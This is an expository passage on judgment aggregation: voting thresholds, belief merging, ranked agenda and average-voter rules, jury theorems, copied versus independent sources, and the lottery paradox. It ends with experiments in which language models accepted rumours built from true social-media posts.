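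### Raising the threshold

A stricter vote on the premises can guarantee that at least one source accepts the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion needs all of $m$ premises, and more than $(m-1)/m$ of the $n$ sources accept each one. Then fewer than $n/m$ sources reject any given premise, so the total number of rejections is less than

$$m \times \frac{n}{m} = n.$$

If there are fewer than $n$ rejections, at least one of the $n$ sources has rejected nothing. That source accepts every premise, so it also accepts the conclusion.

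With three premises, each needs more than two-thirds support; with five, more than 80%; and with ten, more than 90%. In the employees' case each premise has exactly two-thirds, so $r$ does not follow. The guarantee still allows conclusions with little support. If 81 out of 100 sources accept each of five premises, each premise has 19 rejections, for a total of 95. If those come from 95 different sources, the procedure accepts a conclusion that only five sources hold.

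The threshold also has to suit the logic of the conclusion. In the journal example, where any one of three complaints is enough to reject the paper, the system should accept a complaint once a third of the referees make it. Nehring shows that with three or more premises, no single set of thresholds protects unanimity for both "all of these" and "any of these" conclusions. A system therefore has to identify an argument's logical structure before it can choose a threshold. Arguments that mix the two forms can need stricter thresholds than either form alone. In Nehring's six-premise example, at least one threshold must be as extreme as 90%, whereas a conclusion that simply requires all six premises needs only five-sixths.

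A different threshold applies if the system votes on $r$ directly instead of deducing it. The $m$ premises and "not $r$" make $m+1$ claims that cannot all be true. If more than $m/(m+1)$ of the sources accepted each claim, the same counting argument shows that at least one source would accept them all, which a consistent source cannot do. So a threshold of $m/(m+1)$, which is 75% for three premises and about 83% for five, rules out this contradiction. Grossi and Pigozzi give the general version, in which the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set replaces $m+1$.

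Four sources are enough to show that the two thresholds do different jobs:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Source 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Source 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Source 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Largest camp | 75% yes | 75% yes | 75% yes | 75% no |

Suppose the system accepts anything with more than two-thirds support. If the sources vote only on the premises, the system accepts all three and deduces $r$, which Source 4 also accepts. If they vote on all four columns, the system accepts $a$, $b$, $c$ and "not $r$", which is a contradiction. Requiring more than 75% support removes the contradiction, but then the system accepts nothing.

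The guarantee fails if some sources are silent on a premise and the system measures support only among the sources that address it. For example, suppose a trail is open if and only if all five of its sections are clear. Five rangers each walk a different section and report it clear. Each has also heard that a tree is down on one of the other sections, so each reports that the trail is closed. Every section has one report that it is clear and none that it is blocked, which is 100% support. The system therefore concludes that the trail is open, although all five rangers reported it closed.

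Treating silence as a failure to accept restores the guarantee, because each section then has the support of only one ranger in five. But then a conclusion can pass only if some source covers every premise, and a system that had found such a source could have cited it alone.

The strictest threshold is unanimity. For the employees, only "not $r$" meets it. Unanimity passes both tests because everything in the output is also in every source. The output also includes everything that follows from it, since every source accepts the consequences of the shared claims. However, the report can be empty, as with the thirty pages on different parts of a subject.

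### Choosing the closest consistent answer

Belief merging compares whole sets of judgments about a subject. The designer sets the rules that any answer must obey, which computer scientists call *integrity constraints*. A merging operator then chooses the answer closest to the sources from those that obey the rules. The simplest measure of closeness is *Hamming distance*, the number of claims on which two judgment sets differ. A distance-based procedure can add up each answer's distances to all the sources and choose the answer with the lowest total.

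Here are the totals for the employees:

| Possible answer | Employee 1 | Employee 2 | Employee 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept $a$, $b$, $c$ and $r$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Employee 1's answer | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Employee 2's answer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Employee 3's answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Accept only $a$ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Reject everything | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

(Accepting only $b$ or only $c$ also gives a total of 5.) The three employees' own answers tie for first place, and all of them reject $r$. Merging therefore avoids the conclusion that none of them holds here, but it needs a tie-breaker to determine which premise fails.

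It always rejects $r$ when all the sources do, as long as $r$ is true exactly when every premise is. The only consistent answer that accepts $r$ also accepts every premise. Each source rejects at least one premise, so we can pick a premise that $k \geq 1$ of the $n$ sources reject. Switching to reject $r$ removes $n$ disagreements, and switching to reject that premise removes $k$ and adds $n-k$. The total falls by $2k$, so accepting everything is not the closest answer.

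Merging can still overrule a majority. Pigozzi and Hartmann apply it to a case with seven judges. Three find that the defendant had a contractual obligation and broke it, two accept only the obligation, and two accept only the breach, so four of the seven find the defendant not liable. But the merged verdict is "liable", because accepting both the obligation and the breach has the smallest total distance, 8, compared with 10, 10 and 13 for the alternatives.

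Merging also handles missing opinions more easily than voting does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a source with no view on a claim is compatible with either answer, so the operator measures the distance to whichever is nearer. For the four vaccine experts, the closest answer is that all four vaccines work. Its total distance is 1, because it conflicts only with one expert's claim that vaccine A doesn't work. The answer includes vaccine C, which no expert endorsed or rejected, and vaccine D, which was endorsed only by the expert who was overruled about A.

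If all the sources and constraints are true, merging returns their combined content and everything that follows from it. One of the standard postulates for merging operators requires this whenever the sources and constraints are compatible. So merging can combine one source's rule about snow with another's weather report and conclude that the shop is shut. A system loses this conclusion if it first checks each source separately for whether the shop is shut, because neither source settles that alone. An agent can lose conclusions in the same way if it reduces each page to answers to fixed questions before comparing pages.

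Merging by total distance satisfies another postulate, that a view repeated enough times will always prevail. This is sensible if each repetition comes from a separate witness, but not if thirty websites have reprinted the same press release.

### When merging accepts what every source rejects

A more complicated conclusion can make merging fail the unanimity test. Suppose a bridge may open only if it fails at most one of nine safety checks. Nine inspectors each report two failures: Inspector 1 on checks 1 and 2, Inspector 2 on checks 2 and 3, and so on to Inspector 9, on checks 9 and 1. All nine conclude that the bridge must stay closed, but on each check, seven of them report a pass.

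The possible answers have these total distances:

- *All nine checks pass and the bridge opens.* Each inspector disagrees about two checks and about opening the bridge, so the total is $9 \times 3 = 27$.
- *One check fails and the bridge opens.* Two inspectors disagree about each of eight checks, seven disagree about the ninth, and all nine disagree about opening. The total is $16 + 7 + 9 = 32$.
- *Two checks fail and the bridge stays closed.* Two inspectors disagree about each of seven checks and seven disagree about each of the other two. The total is $14 + 14 = 28$.
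- *More than two checks fail.* Each extra failure adds 5 to the total of 28.

Merging therefore yields the conclusion that the bridge passed every check and may open. All the votes in favour of the individual checks together outweigh the nine inspectors' votes against opening. With $m$ checks and $m$ inspectors in the same pattern, opening scores $3m$ and the best alternative scores $4m-8$, and the lower score wins. The two tie at eight checks, so nine is the smallest number at which opening wins outright.

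*A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2015) lists this rule among several that do not preserve unanimity. For some groups of sources, every tied answer goes against a claim they all accept, so no method of breaking ties can prevent the failure in these cases.

Raising the threshold for each check doesn't solve the problem. Eight passes are enough to open the bridge, so each check would need approval from more than seven-eighths of the inspectors to rule out opening a bridge that all of them would close. But suppose there are ten inspectors, five of whom fail only check 1 and five of whom fail only check 2. All ten say the bridge may open. Checks 1 and 2 are each approved by only half the inspectors, so both fail under the stricter rule and the bridge stays closed. To avoid that mistake, the threshold must be no higher than one-half.

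Nehring proves a general result about conclusions that require at least $L$ of $K$ premises, where $K$ is four or more and $L$ is neither 1 nor $K$. Any procedure that settles each premise by a separate vote will sometimes overrule a unanimous view of the conclusion, unless one source dictates the result. (The result assumes that the procedure follows unanimous views of each premise and that added support for a premise never causes the procedure to reject it.) A designer can avoid this by leaving some premises unsettled. If checks that fall short of seven-eighths are left unsettled, the system never approves a bridge that all the inspectors would close, but it can't determine whether the ten inspectors' bridge may open.

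Replacing Hamming distance with the measure Duddy and Piggins proposed does not prevent the failure. They criticised Hamming distance for counting the same disagreement twice. An employee who comes to accept the one premise they doubted must also accept $r$, so a single change of mind counts as two. Duddy and Piggins instead count the smallest number of logically coherent steps between two judgment sets. On that measure, accepting everything is one step from each employee, for a total of 3, while each employee's own answer is two steps from each of the others, for a total of 4. Merging now accepts $r$, because the new measure removes the separate weight that double counting gave to the employees' views on $r$. In the bridge example, the new measure widens the margin from 27 against 28 to 18 against 28.

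A compromise can also reject a claim that every source accepts. Some operators minimise the largest disagreement with any single source, rather than the total disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two financial experts, one who expects four shares to rise and one who expects all four to fall. The compromise is that two will rise and two will fall. If the claims being combined include "all four will move in the same direction", the compromise rejects it even though both experts accept it. Lang and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that an operator of this kind fails to preserve unanimity.

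Another repair is to take the majority verdict on each claim, then change as few verdicts as possible to make them consistent. Lang and colleagues show that this can reject something that all the sources accept. In a smaller version of their example, three listings describe a festival. The first puts it in the park in June, the second in the stadium in July, and the third on the beach in September. The majority verdicts are that the festival will take place, that if it does it will be in June or July, and that if it does it will be in the park or the stadium. But majorities also reject each of June, July, the park and the stadium. Repairing the date and the venue separately takes two changes. Reversing the verdict that the festival will take place takes only one, so the result is that there is no festival. An editor, human or machine, told to fix a draft's contradictions with the fewest possible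 edits could make the same mistake.

### Deciding claims in order

A system can also avoid contradictions by settling one claim at a time and letting earlier decisions restrict later ones. The result is always consistent, but it can depend on the order in which the claims are settled. Grossi and Pigozzi retell an example from Dietrich and List about three presidents considering action against another country. The claims are that the country has weapons of mass destruction ($p$), that action is right if and only if the country has them, and that action is right ($q$).

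| | $p$ | $p$ if and only if $q$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| President 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| President 2 | no | no | yes |
| President 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

Whoever sets the order in which the presidents consider the propositions can choose the outcome. If they begin with $p$, they decide that the country has no such weapons, then accept the link, and so must reject action. If they begin with $q$, they decide on action, then accept the link, and so must conclude that the country has the weapons.

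The employees accept $r$ if they vote on the premises first and reject it if they vote on $r$ first. Voting in a fixed order can therefore fail the unanimity test. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2016) found in *Unanimity overruled* that some order of decisions can fail it in a large class of problems, including ranking four or more alternatives.

The *ranked agenda rule* avoids the failure by considering claims in order of how many sources accept them, starting with the most widely accepted, and skipping any that contradict what has already been accepted. Claims that all the sources accept come first. These can't contradict one another, because each source accepts all of them and is itself consistent, so the rule accepts them all. This is why the rule always preserves unanimity, as Lang and colleagues prove.

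For the employees, the rule begins with "not $r$", which has three votes. It then accepts two of the premises and must reject the third. For the bridge, it begins with "the bridge must stay closed", accepts seven of the checks as passed, and marks the remaining two as failed. The tied votes don't determine which two, and only nine of the 36 possible pairs match any inspector's report. A careful writer would report that the bridge must stay closed because at least two checks failed, and that the inspectors disagree about which.

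A drawback of the ranked agenda rule is that a small lead in votes can matter a great deal. In a 17-voter example from Lang and colleagues, the rule keeps one claim with eleven votes and drops two claims with ten votes each. Merging by Hamming distance instead keeps the two claims and drops the one.

Lang and colleagues prove that the *Young rule* also preserves unanimity. The rule removes as few sources as it can to make the majorities consistent, and any claim that all the sources accept survives because the remaining sources still accept it. In the employee example, removing one employee is enough. In the bridge example, the rule has to remove five of the nine inspectors. At most two inspectors fail the bridge on any one check, so as long as five or more inspectors remain, every check still has a majority in its favour and the majorities stay inconsistent.

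The ranked agenda rule, the Young rule and merging by total Hamming distance all return the majority verdicts in ordinary cases, where these verdicts are complete and consistent. The rules can give different results only when the majority verdicts are incomplete or inconsistent.

### Adopting one source

The simplest way to pass both tests is to choose one source and adopt its whole judgment set. The *average-voter rule*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Grandi, chooses the source whose judgments have the smallest total distance from the others'. The result is consistent because the chosen source is consistent, and at least that source accepts everything in it. The rule isn't a dictatorship, because the source it chooses depends on the group.

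Any of the three employees could represent the others, because each has a total of 4. The nine inspectors also tie, with a total of 28 each. Full merging lowers the total by one, to 27, but only by opening the bridge.

But the chosen source may be wrong about something that all the others got right, and the system then adopts the error. The system also gives up every conclusion that depends on combining sources, including the closed shop. If pages copy one another, the most representative page may simply be the most copied one.

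A related method is to adopt the complete judgment set that the largest number of sources share. Merging does this when it treats any two different sets as equally far apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that merging with this distance resists strategic lying, while merging with Hamming distance generally does not. But long documents rarely agree on everything, so usually each set would have one vote and all the sets would tie.

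### When a majority vote is safe

Majorities can't contradict one another if the sources disagree in a sufficiently orderly way. A group is *unidimensionally aligned* if its members can stand in a line so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. Grossi and Pigozzi give this example:

| | Voter 3 | Voter 2 | Voter 5 | Voter 4 | Voter 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
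| $p$ | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| $q$ | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| $r$ | yes | no | no | no | no |

Voter 5 stands in the middle of the line. Any majority in the line includes the middle voter, so the majority verdicts are the same as Voter 5's, which are consistent. They also pass the unanimity test, because Voter 5 accepts them all. With an even number of sources, the two in the middle may disagree on some claims, and the vote leaves those claims open.

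The employees can't form such a line. Only one employee rejects $a$, and that employee must therefore stand at one end. The same is true of $b$ and $c$. Because a different employee rejects each one, three employees would have to stand at the ends of a line that has only two.

For estimates, Dietrich and List describe a condition called *comonotonicity*. It holds if, for any two sources, one gives figures at least as high as the other's on every variable. Suppose a pessimist, a moderate and an optimist forecast productivity of 100,000, 110,000 and 120,000 euros and a workforce of 20, 25 and 30 million. Their GDP forecasts are then 2,000, 2,750 and 3,600 billion euros. The medians are the moderate's forecasts, so they multiply correctly. Medians also remain consistent if the sources can be put in an order in which some variables only rise and the others only fall. The three experts in the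 earlier GDP example don't meet even this weaker condition. In order of increasing productivity, their GDP forecasts fall from 3,393 to 2,756 billion and then rise to 2,900 billion.

Majority voting avoids contradiction even when the sources don't fit on a line, provided they satisfy *value restriction*. This requires every minimally inconsistent set of claims to include two that no source accepts together. Any two majorities share at least one source, so at most one of those two claims can get a majority, and the claims in the set can't all be accepted.

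Sources that differ mainly in how cautious or optimistic they are may well satisfy one of these conditions, but sources with different specialities, each doubting a different part of an argument, probably won't. A system can check whether the sources it has retrieved satisfy one of the conditions and, if they do, take a simple majority.

### What the procedures cost

Computing the closest consistent answer can be slow. Nine independent premises allow $2^9 = 512$ combinations, but thirty allow more than a billion. Clever algorithms don't have to try them all, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that merging by Hamming distance still has high computational complexity. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, calls the amount of computation a serious shortcoming of judgment aggregation, but notes that researchers have found ways to optimise other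 computationally demanding problems in logic. The average-voter rule takes much less computation, with only 435 comparisons between pairs for thirty sources. The ranked agenda rule has to check each new claim against those it has already accepted, and each check can be hard to compute if the claims are connected in complicated ways.

The table assumes that every source is consistent and answers every question. The two supermajority rows apply to conclusions that require all $m$ premises. Claims that do not meet the threshold remain undecided.

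| Procedure | Result for the employees | Always consistent? | Can include a claim every source rejects? | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on every claim | $a$, $b$, $c$, not $r$ | No | No | Contradictions |
| Premise-based majority | $a$, $b$, $c$, $r$ | Yes, if the premises are independent | Yes | Depends on what counts as a premise |
| Conclusion-based majority | Not $r$ | Yes, for one conclusion | No | No reasons |
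| More than $(m-1)/m$ on each premise, then deduction | Nothing accepted | Yes | No | Needs near-agreement; silence breaks it |
| More than $m/(m+1)$ on every claim | Not $r$ | Yes | No | Leaves many claims open |
| Unanimity | Not $r$ | Yes | No | One source can block any claim |
| Fixed priority order | $r$ or not $r$, depending on the order | Yes | Yes | Whoever sets the order can steer the result |
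| Ranked agenda | Not $r$ and two premises (tie) | Yes | No | Small leads can decide a lot |
| Merging by total Hamming distance | One employee's answer (tie) | Yes | Yes, as with the bridge | Heavy computation |
| Most representative source | One employee's answer (tie) | Yes | No | Discards what the other sources add |

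## Probability: when a combined conclusion deserves belief

A procedure can pass both the consistency and unanimity tests and still give a false answer, for instance by adopting the judgments of one badly informed source. How often it gives a true answer depends on how reliable the sources are and whether their errors are independent.

### Three sources and two premises

Suppose a conclusion is true exactly when two premises are both true. Three sources judge the premises, and each judgment has a 70% chance of being right, independently of all the others. Each source accepts the conclusion if it accepts both premises. The probability that at least two of the three sources are right about a particular premise is

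$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

If both premises are true, the premise-based procedure (vote on the premises, then deduce) accepts the conclusion whenever the majority is right about each premise, which has probability $0.784^2$, or 61%. The conclusion-based procedure accepts the conclusion only if at least two of the three sources each accept both premises. Each source does so with probability $0.7^2 = 0.49$, so at least two do about 49% of the time.

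If one premise is false, either procedure can wrongly accept the conclusion. The premise-based procedure does so when the majority is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, which has a probability of $0.784 \times 0.216$, or 17%. The conclusion-based procedure does so with a probability of 11%.

The premise-based procedure therefore finds more true conclusions but also accepts more false ones. If each premise independently has a 50% chance of being true, these two effects almost cancel out, and the premise-based procedure is right 80.7% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the conclusion-based procedure.

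Bovens and Rabinowicz's *Democracy and Argument*, a short version of their *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006), makes this comparison for any odd number of equally reliable, independent voters. Their example is a university department deciding whether a candidate deserves tenure, which requires both good teaching and good research. They distinguish reaching the right verdict from reaching it for the right reasons. If the candidate is good at teaching but weak at research, a voter who believes the reverse will correctly oppose tenure despite being wrong about both premises.

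If a verdict counts only when it is reached for the right reasons, the premise-based procedure is always better. Whenever a single majority is right about both premises, a majority is also right about each, but a majority can be right about each premise without any single majority being right about both. In the three-source example, the premise-based procedure is right for the right reasons 61% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure only 49%. If the reasons don't matter, the conclusion-based procedure can be better when voters are few and not very reliable, and when the premises are seldom true. Its advantage comes from errors that happen to lead to the right verdict. That advantage is of little use in a cited report, because readers see the premises and may rely on them for something else.

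### What more sources add

Here is what happens when more sources of the same quality join the example:

| Sources | Both premises true: premise-based accepts | Both premises true: conclusion-based accepts | One premise false: premise-based accepts | One premise false: conclusion-based accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 49% | 17% | 11% |
| 11 | 85% | 47% | 7% | 1% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 42% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

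The conclusion-based procedure gets worse at recognising a true conclusion as the group grows. Each source has only a 49% chance of accepting the conclusion, so in a larger group the share that accepts it settles near 49%, just short of a majority. At 72% reliability, the chance would be 52% and a larger group would help. List (2002) shows in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* that the dividing line for two premises is a reliability of $\sqrt{0.5}$, about 70.7%.

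The two procedures disagree exactly when the majority verdicts contradict one another. List proves that if both premises are true and the sources' reliability is between 50% and 70.7%, the probability of a contradiction approaches 1 as the group grows. If reliability is above 70.7%, or if it is above 50% and at least one premise is false, that probability approaches 0. A contradiction in a large group of independent sources with reliability between 50% and 70.7% is therefore a sign that the conclusion is true.

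Some of this effect appears even with three sources. Their majorities contradict one another only if one source accepts both premises and the other two each accept a different one, as in the breach-of-contract case. Each premise then has two votes for it and one against. If each premise began at 50% and the sources are 70% reliable, each premise is now 70% likely to be true, and the probability of the conclusion rises from 25% to 49%.

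How often contradictions occur depends on the number of sources and how likely each is to accept both premises, only one or neither. List calculates that if sources are equally likely to accept both premises, only the first, only the second or neither, the probability of a contradiction is 9% with three sources and approaches 25% in large groups. If the chance of accepting both rises to 26% and the chance of accepting neither falls to 24%, the probability approaches 100% as the group grows, but is still only 54% with 1,001 sources. Contradictions do not occur if each source is either right about both premises or wrong about both.

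Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, place merging by Hamming distance between the two procedures. They give the sources' views on the conclusion a weight $t$, compared with a weight of 1 for each premise. The premise-based procedure has $t=0$, merging has $t=1$, and the conclusion-based procedure is the limit as $t$ grows. With many sources of reliability $p$ and two true premises, the procedure accepts the conclusion if

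$$(2p-1) + t(2p^2-1) > 0.$$

The first term is the sources' margin in favour of each premise. The second is their weighted margin on the conclusion, which is negative unless $p$ exceeds 70.7%. Merging therefore needs a reliability above 61.8%, whereas the premise-based procedure needs only 50%. Hartmann and colleagues state their thresholds for any number of premises, but $p^2$ is the probability that a source accepts two premises. With ten premises, the term should be $p^{10}$, which raises the threshold to about 83.5% for merging and 93.3% for the conclusion-based procedure.

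They also compared these procedures with an ideal decision-maker who knows the sources' reliability and each premise's prior probability. With eleven sources, the premise-based procedure came close to this ideal. It still did well when they treated a false acceptance as much worse than a false rejection. In small groups of barely reliable sources, however, it accepted too many false conclusions.

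Hartmann and colleagues conclude that someone who has to guess an advisory board's reliability should overestimate it rather than underestimate it. This advice depends on the board members making independent mistakes. A reader who overestimates the reliability of ten web pages that share one mistake will be very confident in a false conclusion.

### Shared evidence sets a ceiling

In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Results of this kind are called jury theorems. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List extend Condorcet's theorem to estimates and to several connected questions at once. They begin with the statistician Francis Galton, who collected about 800 guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair. The median guess was 1,207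 pounds and the true weight was 1,198.

Their Theorem 4 assumes that the sources are independent once the true answers are fixed, that their judgments follow the same probability distribution, and that they are competent on every question. A source is competent on a question if its chance of guessing too high is below one half, and so is its chance of guessing too low. Then the probability that the median is exactly right rises with the number of sources and approaches 1. Contradictions between the medians also disappear, because true answers can't contradict one another.

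The competence assumption is stricter than it looks. If a source has a 52% chance of not guessing too high and a 52% chance of not guessing too low, it must guess the exact figure 4% of the time. The assumption fails in the example with two premises because, when both are true, each source has only a 49% chance of being right about the conclusion. This is why adding sources doesn't remove the contradiction.

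Dietrich and List call the assumptions of Theorem 4 "very unrealistic", mainly because sources often share evidence. Keeping the sources apart does not solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that votes can be correlated even if no voter influences another, because the same outside causes affect them all. Two reporters who have never met will make the same mistake if both trust the same faulty press release.

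In Theorem 5, these common causes are part of the situation in which the sources form their judgments. The sources need to be independent only once those causes are fixed, and they can do worse than chance in some situations. But they must *tend* to be competent, meaning that a reliability of 60% must be at least as probable as one of 40%, and likewise for every other pair equally far above and below 50%. Larger groups are then more accurate than smaller ones, but their accuracy approaches a limit below 100% unless the sources are competent in every situation.

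For example, suppose the shared evidence on a yes-or-no question is sound 80% of the time and misleading 20%. Each source has a 70% chance of being right when the evidence is sound and a 30% chance when it is misleading. One source is right 62% of the time, a majority of three 67% and a majority of eleven 75%. Adding more sources cannot raise this above 80%. If a conclusion needs two true premises, each with its own separate body of evidence like this one, even a very large group using the premise-based procedure will recognise a true conclusion only 64% of the time.

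Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, had found the same kind of limit for juries. Their example of misleading evidence is an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to a crime scene. If ten jurors vote to acquit a defendant you know to be guilty, the eleventh will probably do the same, because the evidence has probably misled them all. Adding jurors can correct individual misreadings of the evidence, but it doesn't help when the evidence itself is misleading. A hundred articles interpreting one survey have the same limitation, so a second survey may be more informative than all of them.

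The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why describing the situation in just the right amount of detail rarely rescues the more optimistic theorem. Independence is plausible only if the description includes the common causes, such as a witness who seems honest but is lying. But the more common causes it includes, the less plausible it is that voters do better than chance in every situation described.

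### Counting reports and copies

The value of another report can be calculated with *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, so the odds are 1 to 4. A news outlet publishes a report that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. A second, independent report of the same quality raises them to 9 to 4, or 69%. If the second outlet automatically copies the first, its report would have followed the first whether or not the claim was true, so the probability stays at 43%.

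Often nobody knows whether a report is a copy. Suppose that an outlet working alone would report the claim 60% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and that there is a 50% chance that the second outlet simply repeats the first. After the first report, the chance that the second appears is 80% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. The second report therefore multiplies the odds by only four-thirds, which raises the probability from about 43% to 50%. An independent report would have raised it to about 69%, so an even chance of copying removes nearly three-quarters of the increase.

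*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) notes that journalism's two-source rule counts independent sources, however many outlets publish the story. The paper also warns against grouping reports by event, because that would merge independent confirmations with copies. If two reporters watch the same fire and write similar articles, a system that discards one as a duplicate loses evidence.

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proposes grouping records by labels that show which ones depend on the same source. The grouping happens before the model writes its answer, so repeating a record doesn't give it more weight. Grouping at this stage is a sensible way to handle copies, but the labels may be hard to obtain, since a web page may reprint a press release without crediting it.

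A research agent can also create dependence between its own parts. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents may provide much less independent information than their three messages suggest if they share a model family, a document collection, a tool or an intermediate result. The same problem affects models that judge one another's work. In the paper's experiments, a model adopted another system's wrong answer more often when the model already found that answer plausible. Two systems may therefore agree because they shared a weakness from the start.

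### When every source rejects a true conclusion

When sources make independent mistakes, a conclusion can deserve belief even though none of them accepts it. The three employees deciding whether to buy a safety guard accept each of three premises by two votes to one, but each employee rejects the conclusion, which requires all three premises. Suppose each premise had an independent 50% chance of being true before the vote, and each judgment has an independent 70% chance of being right. The votes raise the probability of each premise to 70%, and that of the conclusion from 12.5% to 34%. If each judgment instead has an 80% chance of being right, the conclusion's probability reaches 51%, so it is more likely true than false even though every employee rejects it.

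Larger groups give more striking results. In the example with ten conditions and ten sources, each source disputes a different condition and accepts the other nine, so all ten reject the conclusion. Under the same assumptions, the conclusion is still 99% likely if the sources are 70% reliable, and 68% likely if they are 60% reliable, because nine sources accept each condition and only one disputes it.

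These figures are based on the assumption that the sources' only evidence about the conclusion is their views on the premises. An engineer might reject "the machine is safe" after watching it catch fire, without knowing which part failed. A calculation that used only the engineer's views on each part would miss the most important evidence. Hartmann and colleagues note that people may reason from the conclusion back to the premises, in which case their judgments on the premises are not independent.

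Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives a related reason not to defer automatically to unanimity. He calls agreement *spurious* when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. In his example, everyone in a small, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some want it because they expect foreign business to end the old way of life. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience. Mongin argues that an outside organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to fund the bridge or as a reason to refuse.

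That argument concerns preferences, but Mongin also shows that an observer can be right to reverse a unanimous belief. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each person whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball will answer "odd", because the other person probably drew a black one. Someone who drew a black ball will answer "even" for the same reason.

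Both people answer "odd". The observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is two, which is even. Each person reasoned well from what they knew, but the total is certain to be even, which both thought unlikely. They would also change their minds if they heard each other's answers. The observer can reach the right conclusion only by knowing what evidence must lie behind each answer, and a system that records the answers as two votes for "odd" loses that information.

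The researchers whose work Swanson combined into his fish-oil hypothesis had never considered its conclusion, let alone rejected it. Because the two literatures did not cite each other, one was unlikely to have copied its errors from the other. The link between them was still untested, but a hypothesis can be worth testing at a probability far too low to justify prescribing the treatment. The right report in 1986 would have been that fish oil deserved a trial, which a system that can only accept or reject claims cannot express.

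### Long arguments and the lottery

Each uncertain step makes an argument more likely to fail. If an argument needs five independent steps and each is 90% likely to hold, the probability that all five hold is $0.9^5$, or 59%. With ten steps it is 35%. An agent that judges each step separately could accept all ten, and therefore the conclusion, even though the argument probably fails.

If five links are each 90% likely to hold but are not independent, the probability that all five hold can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 90% if the links always hold or fail together, and 50% if no two ever fail at once. The conclusion may also be true for some other reason when the argument fails. If that happens in 20% of those cases, and the links are independent, the conclusion is 67% likely. A good estimate therefore needs both the strength of the argument and the chance that the conclusion is true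 even if the argument fails.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg's *lottery paradox* shows that claims can each be very likely and together imply something false, even when their sources are reliable, agree and haven't copied each other. Suppose we accept any claim that is more than 99% likely, and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so we accept that it will lose. Together these claims imply that no ticket will win, but we know that one will. Any threshold below 100% fails in the same way for a large enough lottery.

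Kyburg's solution was to stop combining accepted claims freely. One can accept that each ticket will lose without accepting that they all will. Many other philosophers don't accept that each ticket will lose, only that each is very likely to lose. Both solutions prevent a system from treating a list of well-supported sentences as certain premises. If a report contains 100 independent claims that are each 99% likely to be true, the probability that it contains no errors is only 37%.

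If a research agent writes "the ticket will lose" in its notes, it leaves out the 0.1% chance of winning, which another agent will need when it combines the notes. Ordinary arguments also need these probabilities. For a conclusion to be 90% likely after five independent steps, each step must be about 98% likely, and an agent can't check this if each step is marked only as "accepted".

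## Experiments: models given only true statements

The calculations so far assume that sources make mistakes. Hu and colleagues tried to remove those mistakes by giving language models short feeds of social-media posts, each consistent with the record of a real news event. They then asked the models about a claim that no single post established. On average, the models accepted the claim more than 70% of the time.

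### The rumour experiment

The claims were rumours that circulated on Twitter during six events in 2014 and 2015: the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo, a hostage-taking in a Sydney café, the unrest in Ferguson, a shooting in Ottawa, the crash of a Germanwings airliner, and a period when Vladimir Putin was not seen in public. For each of the 1,090 rumours the researchers counted, a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) composed a feed from material about the same event. The feed had to make the rumour seem plausible without stating it as fact.

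The model first read the feed without seeing the rumour, and reported what it identified as the main claim, its reasons and its confidence. The researchers then showed the model the rumour and asked whether the feed supported it. They ran the test five times for each model and rumour, and calculated the share of runs in which the model answered yes.

Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumour in more than 65% of runs. The eight proprietary models averaged 74.4%, and the six open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 70.3%.

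| Model family | Share of runs accepting the rumour |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | mini 83.1%, full size 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | nano 85.5%, mini 72.7%, full size 65.9% |
| Claude Haiku | version 3 91.5%, version 3.5 76.7%, version 4.5 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B 55.4%, 7B 67.1%, 14B 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 1.5B 71.6%, 7B 79.2%, 14B 76.8% |

The B figures give a model's size in billions of parameters. Larger GPT models and newer Claude models accepted fewer rumours, but larger Qwen models accepted more. The newest model in the table, Claude Haiku 4.5, dates from October 2025, so the table is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Haiku 4.5's lower rate is an improvement only if it still accepts claims that the evidence establishes, but Hu and colleagues tested that on other models.
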